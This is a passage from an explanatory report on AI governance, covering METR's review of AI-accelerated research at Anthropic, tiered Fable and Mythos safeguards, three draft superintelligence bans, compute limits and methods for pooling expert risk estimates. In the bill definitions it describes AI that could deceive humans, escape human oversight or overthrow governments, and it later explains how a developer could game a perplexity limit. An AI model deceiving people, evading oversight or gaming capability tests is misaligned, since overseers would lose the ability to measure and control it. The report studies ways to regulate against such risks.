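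The baseline is also open to dispute. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, but METR compared the past year with the period before October 2025. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. It also warned that the benchmarks mostly measure tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may have improved most.

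Cotra supports her conclusion by working out how much faster researchers must be for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If better methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in METR's findings.

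Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without more experiments, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she raises the figure to about 10.

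This is close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal workplace polls on Slack, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it adds little support for her estimate. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company.

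People had already disagreed about a smaller claim of the same kind. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, according to the news site The Decoder. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Most people who say "four times as productive" probably mean something weaker, such as producing four times as much code.

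#### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning about what causes the speed-up. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to put an exact number on the speed-up, and promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full reply.

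McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and the holder of that post was one of the two decision-makers for Opus 4.6. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. Its team disagreed about some of the evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. They are still better placed than in February, when Anthropic's staff supplied nearly all the evidence and also interpreted it.

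Better public tests would help, but public tests are also reaching their limits. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A range that wide can't show whether a model is near a threshold. In November, METR staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

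### Fable and Mythos: one model for different users

Companies can also avoid giving a model a single class. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has filters that detect risky requests, mainly about cyberattacks and biology, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos has fewer such restrictions, and Anthropic limits who may use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

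Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same abilities but differ in their users and safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, and that Fable 5 performed like Mythos 5 in those sessions. If Fable passed some questions from the university lab with the protein program to the weaker model, the lab could apply for Mythos. An anonymous user with the same questions could not get the stronger model's answers.

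Sorting users can reduce both kinds of error. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people asking questions that could serve either medicine or a weapon, 10 mean harm. A filter applied to everyone stops those 10 but also blocks 990 legitimate researchers. If Anthropic exempts approved organisations and 900 of the researchers work for them, the filter blocks only 90. This fails if one of the 10 works for an approved organisation or steals an account there, so much depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants. Those checks may wrongly exclude small, little-known labs.

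The filters also misjudge cases. Interconnects described those for biology and cybersecurity as quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating, but they notify users when they intervene. Anthropic's safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, which did not notify users, drew more anger. The company disclosed it in the system card and said it affected only 0.03% of requests and 0.1% of organisations. Critics replied that far more people would now suspect interference whenever the model gave a strange answer about machine learning. Users who don't know that a filter has acted can't contest the classification or apply for an exemption.

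Offering separate versions to different users does little about the AI-research threshold, because the people who use Anthropic's models to build better models are its own researchers. They could use the three unreleased models months before any outside customer could apply for access.

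## Can a ban on superintelligence say what it bans?

Anthropic has full access to its own models and still isn't certain whether they have crossed the threshold it set for AI research. Writing a ban on superintelligence is harder, because the definition has to cover something nobody has built and be clear enough for a court to decide whether a particular person has broken the law.

Three drafts, none of them in force, take different approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Earlier that month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a UK bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025 for the United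 States and China to lead. The wording matters because the penalties are heavy. The US bill allows up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the UK bill allows a life sentence.

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the US bill, announced it on 3 September and narrowed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks. At the announcement, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra could be powerful enough to qualify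 as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most cognitive work. If he was right, the announced definition covered a model already on the market.

By 23 September the sponsors were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", whereas equalling people had been enough before. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted the press release with this description.

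Neither wording specifies which people the AI has to outperform. Suppose evaluators divide cognitive work into ten domains, and a model outperforms the average adult in eight of them but the leading specialists in only three. It is a superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but not if the standard is the specialists. The evaluators could also change the result by counting mathematics, programming and physics as one domain or as three.

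The US definition also covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". This part avoids the comparison with people, but nobody can test for such capabilities directly. Evaluators would have to infer them from smaller abilities, as companies do when they test AI on parts of a researcher's job.

The UK bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. It follows from what Sobel told Parliament, that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers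 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill could therefore cover a program that was good only at breaking into military networks, but it would not cover a system that outclassed every living mathematician and posed no threat to the state.

The verbs are joined by "or", so an AI that can get around the police meets that part of the definition. A current model that helps criminals hide their tracks arguably can, so the argument would be about how much damage counts as serious. Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a different definition, in an amendment to a separate bill on cyber security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three, so one that endangered only the UK could be a superintelligence under Sobel's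 bill but not under his amendment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which no current model is. The draft hardly needs this definition, because its rules for developers are based on computing power, and inspectors can count chips and operations without agreeing on what intelligence is. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be prohibited. MIRI's *Summary* adds a prohibition on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about what a well-funded university lab owns, would have to move into monitored facilities.

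### What leads to it

All three drafts also restrict precursors, which are capabilities, resources or research goals that the drafters think lead towards superintelligence. These rules would affect far more people than the definitions, because no superintelligence exists yet.

The US bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the rule that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including for a company's internal use. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the capacity to:

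- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Some of these are poor markers of progress towards superintelligence. Any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email has some capacity to deceive humans. The university lab's protein program might help someone design a toxin, but nobody thinks it is on the way to becoming a superintelligence. The list puts steps towards superintelligence under the same ban as abilities that are dangerous for other reasons.

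The UK bill has three kinds of precursor: resources, skills and "accelerants", which are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The Home Secretary would specify them in regulations, but the bill fixes some in advance. Computing power must be listed as a resource, and its larger suppliers would have to keep and report records of who uses it. The compulsory skills are cyberattack, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Automated AI research must be listed as an accelerant.

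A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. An agent that breaks into a network by itself therefore has the skill, while a chatbot that helps a person plan a cyberattack doesn't. Having such a skill is lawful, but the bill prohibits work designed to produce a "material improvement" in it and requires developers to take precautions, such as filtering their training data. Good intentions and voluntary safety commitments are no defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence, although a court would take safety measures into account when sentencing.

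MIRI's draft restricts research as well as computing power. An early version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article VIII*, lists five kinds of restricted research:

1. improving the methods used to make frontier models, if this makes the models more capable or AI more efficient
2. training models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
3. developing kinds of AI other than machine learning
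4. advances in manufacturing AI chips
5. designing faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort all such work into "Controlled", which governments monitor, and "Banned", which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Read literally, the first item covers a way to make an existing chatbot cheaper to run. MIRI summarises a narrower version, which covers training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed, and explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. This version would ban less harmless work, but its boundary is less certain because "significantly" and "dramatically" are matters of judgment too.

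### The same cases under each draft

The drafts restrict different things. The US bill bans systems based on what they can do. The UK bill mostly bans making systems better at certain things. The draft treaty bans large training runs and some research, regardless of what they produce. The table applies the three drafts to six cases. It leaves out the US bill's temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

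| Case | US bill | UK bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a leading model that already exists | Banned if it has any listed trait | Allowed, unless it threatens national security as defined | Allowed |
| Training a larger successor that is much better at hacking on its own | Banned | Banned if the improvement is "material" | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| Using AI to speed up AI research, with people approving each stage | Banned if the speed-up is "great" | Probably allowed | Controlled or banned, like the same research by people |
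| Letting AI run AI research by itself | Banned | Banned | Controlled or banned, like the same research by people |
| Inventing, without any help from AI, a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power | Not on the list | Probably allowed | Controlled or banned |
| Using the lab's protein program | Banned if it helps to design weapons | Probably allowed, because it can't act independently | Allowed |

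The three proposals would treat Astra, a current frontier model, differently. Under the US bill, OpenAI would probably have to withdraw it, because one listed trait is enough. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using it, but OpenAI could not train a replacement of similar size. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 operations, so a new frontier model would almost certainly exceed the draft's limit of 10^24. The UK bill would not affect Astra unless it met the national security definition, and it would not cover OpenAI's training in the United States, since it applies only to activities that people carry out or direct in the UK.

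The drafts differ most on AI research done by AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, would raise the question of whether a doubling is "great" under the US bill. The test under the UK bill is whether AI systems work with "material autonomy", regardless of the speed of research. This requires that the AI shapes the agenda or methods of the research and that no person has approved them before each material stage. A British lab that used AI mainly as an assistant, as Anthropic does, could probably continue.

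Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments a day and a tired engineer clicks "approve" on each batch. Under the UK bill's section on skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count. The section on automated research has no such clause, so the engineer's clicks might be enough to keep the lab within the law. Adding the clause there would close this loophole, but it would raise a new question about how much attention counts as real approval.

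MIRI's draft avoids that question by restricting the research itself. It would cover a mathematician who found a much cheaper training method with pen and paper, while the two bills would cover her only if she was aiming at superintelligence or recklessly ignoring the risk. But MIRI's draft also restricts what people may study and publish, which the other drafts mostly do not.

Training the protein program took 10^22 operations, exactly the level above which the treaty's monitoring starts, and a run with a hundred times as many operations would be exactly at the prohibited level. The treaty's technical body could authorise specialised runs, such as medical ones, so the lab could apply for permission. Under the US bill, the lab's legal position would depend on whether "uplift" in weapons design includes tools used mostly for vaccine research.

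### When is an improvement "material"?

Much in the UK bill depends on the word "material". An improvement in a precursor skill is material if "a person with relevant expertise" in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity", on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The drafters have a sensible reason to rely on expert judgment, since scores on a fixed test would soon saturate. But the bill does not settle what happens when experts disagree.

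Suppose a lab trains a new model, and ten qualified evaluators look at its results on hacking tasks. Four consider the increase meaningful and six do not. A court could read the test in several ways:

- If any qualified person's opinion is enough, the improvement is material, and it would still be material if only one of the ten thought so.
- If the test refers to an imaginary typical expert, much as the bill's recklessness rule refers to a "reasonable person", the court has to decide which of the ten resembles him.
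- If the experts have to agree, the improvement is not material, and one sceptical evaluator on the company's payroll could block every such finding.

The bill is probably most naturally read as referring to an imaginary expert. In a criminal trial the jury must be sure of guilt, so an honest split among experts would tend to help the accused. But once an improvement counts as material, the bill presumes that the developer's work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The prosecution then only has to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Failing to take the precautions in the regulations is normally enough to show this.

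The experts could also disagree about which earlier version to compare a model with. A model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks might rise by two percentage points every two months, from 40% to 52% over a year. Most evaluators might call each update trivial and the year's change meaningful. The bill does not specify the comparison period or the earlier version, so a developer could comply at every update and still end the year with a meaningfully more capable model.

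The Home Secretary could reduce these problems by regulation, since the bill allows the government to prescribe tests and thresholds. But test results would be evidence, "not conclusive evidence", of whether a model had materially improved. A developer that stays under the threshold could still have made a material improvement, and one that exceeds it could argue that it had not. This makes the test harder to game but leaves everyone with less certainty. The bill also requires regulations to cover general abilities that spill over into precursor skills. Programming is an example, because a model that writes better software usually finds more flaws in it. An evaluator who takes this seriously could find a material improvement in hacking in almost any good new coding model.

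### Objections to the drafts

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the US bill would outlaw models that people already use. He relies on the sponsors' press release, which claimed that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both traits listed in the bill. He points out that people can argue over whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. He also objects that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, and that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

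The press release doesn't settle the bill's legal meaning, and "automate" could mean taking over the whole process or any part of it. If any part counts, the trait covers even AI tools that choose a model's training settings, which is surely more than the sponsors intended. In the same release, Casar described AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", which suggests the narrower meaning. The release also says the planned Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some existing systems might survive in a weakened form. Still, Schlangen is right that, under the text he quotes, possessing a system with one listed trait would be an offence, and the sponsors have said that such systems exist.

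Casar may not regard that as a flaw. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but he also called the ban on precursor traits one of its highlights. He has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would leave out deception and weapons design. Its drafters would have to write the definition that the September bill lacks.

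Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, supports a new AI agency and would consider a pause of several years, but he opposed the US bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, and feared that authoritarians could game its rules. He was responding to the announced definition, which included AI that merely matches people, so his complaint about breadth applies less strongly to the September text. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, though the domestic ban would not wait for them.

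Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which tools well below the current frontier may continue. More capable systems may go ahead only if their developers "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can align and control them. This makes the rule a capability threshold rather than a red line, because a system with good enough safeguards is lawful. It also bases the boundary on existing models, which people can observe, instead of on a kind of system nobody has seen. Applying the rule still takes judgment, because Aguirre defines the frontier by combined intelligence, generality and autonomy. Two experts could rank the same pair of models differently if one is better at research and the other works longer without help.

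The British government refused to support Sobel's bill on the day he presented it. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. The government objected to a ban itself, so a better definition would probably not change its mind. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, partly because they lack government support. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American safety group, praised the US sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

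### The case for a margin

The best defence of broad drafting is that nobody knows where the dangerous boundary is, which is a good reason to stop well before it. MIRI's draft treaty includes this reasoning in its first article, which prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI".

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that training runs become catastrophic somewhere between 10^25 and 10^29 operations, and that each factor of ten is equally likely to contain the boundary. A limit at 10^27 would then have a 50% chance of allowing a catastrophic run, a limit at 10^26 would have a 25% chance, and a limit at 10^24 would have none. People who think the catastrophe would be extinction will want the lowest of these limits, even though it also forbids many harmless runs.

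The margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate it would fall about 80-fold in four years, so the range in the example would begin at about 10^23, and the same limit of 10^24 would have a 23% chance of being too high. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years' progress. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but limiting only one would let AI advance through the other.

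Another reason to stop early is that enforcement gets harder once a dangerous model exists. A ban on training can be enforced at a limited number of large data centres, but after training, governments also have to control who runs the model, which is much more intrusive. If the model can do AI research, it may also find methods that need less computing power and so get around the limits on hardware.

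The drawbacks are large. The limit of 10^24 operations is below models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by then. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead in the field, and that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they think the alternative is worse. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supports the US bill in a personal capacity. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, he said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". Marcus thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical risks. He and Scholz could agree on a definition and still want very different margins.

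A margin is useful only if people can tell where it begins. A developer can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10^24 operations, but it can't easily tell whether its next model will have "the capacity to deceive humans", or whether some expert will later call an improvement meaningful. The US and UK bills therefore have wide margins, but where those margins begin is nearly as uncertain as where the danger begins. The treaty's research categories have the same weakness, but the body that administers them must answer researchers' questions about what is restricted, so a cautious scientist could ask before starting.

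### Who can move the line

If the boundary is uncertain, someone has to be able to correct it, and the drafts give that power to different people. The US ban is permanent, so only Congress could lift it. The new department would write safety rules for advanced AI below superintelligence, and these would replace the temporary pause. Marcus sees the ban's permanence as a defect because companies would have no standard to meet and so no incentive to work toward one. A 2025 public statement had asked for a ban only until there was scientific consensus on safety.

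The UK bill fixes the definition of superintelligence in the Act but lets the Home Secretary extend the list of precursors, provided Parliament votes to approve each new skill or accelerant. Before imposing precautions on developers, the Home Secretary would also have to publish an assessment explaining which dangers they address, how each one helps, and why they are no more restrictive than necessary. This last requirement gives companies some protection against overreach. The government would have to review the assessment at least every six months, which is unusually often.

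In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity because a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a dangerous level, even if the company has broken no rule. The order lasts at most six months, and renewing it requires a new review and a statement to Parliament.

Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body could test new models in secret and update the compute limits. Its director could change key limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The parties would review the whole treaty every three years. Limits would therefore be fairly easy to change if both countries agreed, but either could block a lasting change, even to a limit that had proved too loose.

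### Could one number replace the definitions?

A rule could avoid many of these disputes over wording by setting a limit on a single score that can be computed for every model. The limit would be a capability threshold if developers could cross it only after showing adequate safeguards. One candidate for the score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text piece by piece. Before each new word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The score uses only the probabilities, p, that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came:

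perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might have given 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a lower perplexity of about 2.4.

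Predicting text well requires knowledge of the subject as well as grammar. A model has to know some mathematics to guess the last line of a proof, and some chess to guess the next move in a chess commentary. Perplexity is also more practical than the drafts' definitions because it puts every model on one scale and doesn't require people to agree on a list of domains or on what counts as a meaningful improvement.

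However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at running a long software project without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how much AI research they can do, the ability Casar most wants to restrict.

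The measure would also be easy to game. Before a test, a company could make its model spread its probabilities more evenly. If the model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2 each time, its perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, but its first choice of word and its usefulness can stay the same. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them keep improving their models without reaching the limit. Compute thresholds already have this problem with models that reason at length when they run.

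Some of the gaming is preventable. Companies that want to compare scores would have to use the same text and let outsiders run the test. They would also need text that none of the models had trained on, because a model is much better at predicting a passage it has already seen than a new one.

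## How can conflicting expert judgments be turned into one decision?

Even if everyone measured models the same way, experts would still disagree about how likely a given result is to mean danger. A regulator who hears several different probabilities needs a way to combine them and a threshold above which the combined probability is unacceptable.

### How high is too high?

The regulator can use the same rule as an AI company that is deciding whether to restrict a model as a precaution. Let *p* be the probability that the university lab's protein program can design a dangerous toxin, L the cost of wrongly permitting the program and B the cost of wrongly forbidding it. The regulator should forbid it when:

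*p* > B / (B + L)

With L = 20 and B = 1, the line is at 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The regulator can also defer the decision. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts items into classes should decline to classify one. Let d be the loss from deferring, which includes further tests and the delay to useful work. Deferring has a lower expected loss than permitting when *p* is above d/L, and a lower one than forbidding when *p* is below 1 − d/B. With d = 0.4, the regulator should permit the program when *p* is below 2%, forbid it when *p* is above 60% and defer in between. At 10%, the expected loss is 2 for permitting, 0.9 for forbidding and 0.4 for deferring.

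*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two equally bad errors, which makes the deferral band symmetrical, for example from 20% to 80%. A higher L moves the lower edge of the band down. If L were 1,000, the regulator could permit the program outright only if the probability were below 0.04%. With the original L, the band disappears if deferring costs more than about 0.95, and the 4.8% line applies again. The calculation also assumes that waiting eventually produces the right answer. If a deferral brings no new evidence, it adds its own cost and the regulator still has to decide.

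Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But the regulator only needs to know which band *p* is in. If one expert says 3% and another says 50%, both estimates fall in the band where the regulator should defer.

### Two experts and four answers

Suppose one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 20%. The simplest way to combine these estimates is to average them, which gives about 10%. That is above 4.8%, so the regulator should forbid the program.

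A second method, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The experts' odds are 0.001 and 0.25, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.016, or a probability of 1.6%. Under this method, the regulator should permit the program. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic pooling takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities, while averaging does not. If the first expert had said 0.001%, the average would still be about 10%, but the pooled probability would fall to 0.16%.

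A third method treats each estimate as an update from a shared starting probability. If both experts started at 0.4%, the first one's evidence cut the odds to a quarter and the second one's raised them 62-fold. Together they raise the odds about 16-fold, to a probability of 5.9%. The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Method | Result | Without deferral | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
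| Average | 10% | Forbid | Defer |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | Permit | Permit |
| Combined updates from 0.4% | 5.9% | Forbid | Defer |
| Combined updates from 1% | 2.4% | Permit | Defer |

The experts and the costs are the same in every row, so the different decisions come from the pooling method. The methods can disagree here because rules against rare disasters use a low probability threshold. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for any two estimates, the average and the geometric mean of the odds are on the same side of 50%. At other thresholds they can fall on opposite sides. In this example they lead to different decisions if wrongly permitting the program is between about 9 and 63 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. Outside that range, both methods give the same decision.

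The right method depends on where the experts' numbers come from. Averaging is correct if the estimates follow from rival assumptions, one of which is true. For example, one expert may assume that toxins designed on a computer rarely work, and another that they often do. If the two assumptions are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of the two estimates. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone in a similar position, who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average of those estimates is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, so the two methods put the result on different sides of the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

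Combining updates is correct if the experts started from the same probability and have separate evidence. For example, one might have tested the program's designs in a laboratory while the other studied how similar programs had performed. If both have mostly read the same papers, this method counts those papers twice.

According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean is exactly right in a stranger case, where both experts are equally overconfident and each reports odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence justifies 4 to 1. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that it has also done very well on real forecasts. But it is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the first expert had said 1% instead of 0.1%, the result would have been just above 4.8%, and the regulator should have forbidden the program. Few people can reliably tell a 1-in-100 danger from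 a 1-in-1,000 danger when nothing like it has ever happened.

For dangerous capabilities, averaging is usually easier to defend, because experts often disagree about how the world works and have seen much the same public evidence. But a regulator shouldn't choose averaging just because it gives a more cautious answer. The value of L already includes that caution, so it would be counted twice.

### What structured discussion adds

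Experts can also exchange views before their judgments are combined mathematically. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others.

In a Delphi process, experts' estimates often move closer together, but the reasons they give are more useful. The reasons show whether the experts mean the same thing by "dangerous", whether they rely on the same studies, and whether they disagree about an assumption. A regulator needs to know this to choose a pooling method. After its 16-person survey, Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. In a Delphi process, all sixteen would have seen the reasons on both sides.

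Experts can also agree because they are tired or don't want to stand out. If the facilitator keeps the first-round estimates, readers can see how far people moved and ask whether a new argument explains the change.

### Glyphosate: two agencies, two answers

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has sorted possible causes of cancer into classes since the 1970s. It invites a working group of independent scientists to review the published studies of each agent, such as a chemical or a virus. The group rates three kinds of evidence separately (studies of people, studies of animals, and research on how the agent might cause cancer) and then combines the ratings by a fixed scheme. The table simplifies the scheme that Schubauer-Berigan (2019), in *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs*, summarises:

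| Class | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| Group 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people |
| Group 2A, probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism |
| Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Only one of these |
| Group 3, not classifiable | Everything else |

IARC's Group 3 lets scientists say that they don't know, so they never have to guess to finish a review. But it mixes agents that hardly anyone has studied with agents that cause cancer in animals by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. After 123 volumes of reviews, about half of the roughly 1,000 agents were in Group 3. Only one was in the "probably not carcinogenic" class, which IARC has since abolished. An AI regulator with a class like Group 3 would benefit from recording why each model is in it, because untested models and models with reassuring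 test results call for different next steps.

In March 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The usual explanation is that IARC judges hazard, which is whether an agent can cause cancer under some conditions, while EFSA judges risk, which is how likely it is to do so at the doses people actually get. An earlier version of IARC's *Preamble* described the agency's reviews as "the first step in carcinogen risk assessment", and the reviews had "risks" in their title until IARC's *Preamble* (2019) changed the word to "hazards". EFSA had to advise on whether farmers could keep using glyphosate, so it also proposed a safe daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

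This explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA also rejected the hazard finding. The two agencies reviewed different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used unpublished manufacturer studies. The agencies also interpreted some of the animal experiments differently. More discussion of hazard and risk would not have settled those points, but a joint review of the same studies might have settled some.

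AI panels can also easily confuse hazard with risk. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, so their hazard is the same, but Fable's filters change the risk. If a panel asks its members whether the model is "dangerous", some will answer about the model and others about the product. The question has to specify which users and safeguards the members should assume.

### The EU's scientific panel

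The EU has a standing body for such questions, the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to it on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, on matters such as whether a model poses systemic risk.

The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative. To do so, it needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

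The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all panel members, 31 of 60, to issue an alert, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the alert and may close it without acting. To request information from a company, a member responsible for one of the panel's tasks needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse the request but has to give reasons.

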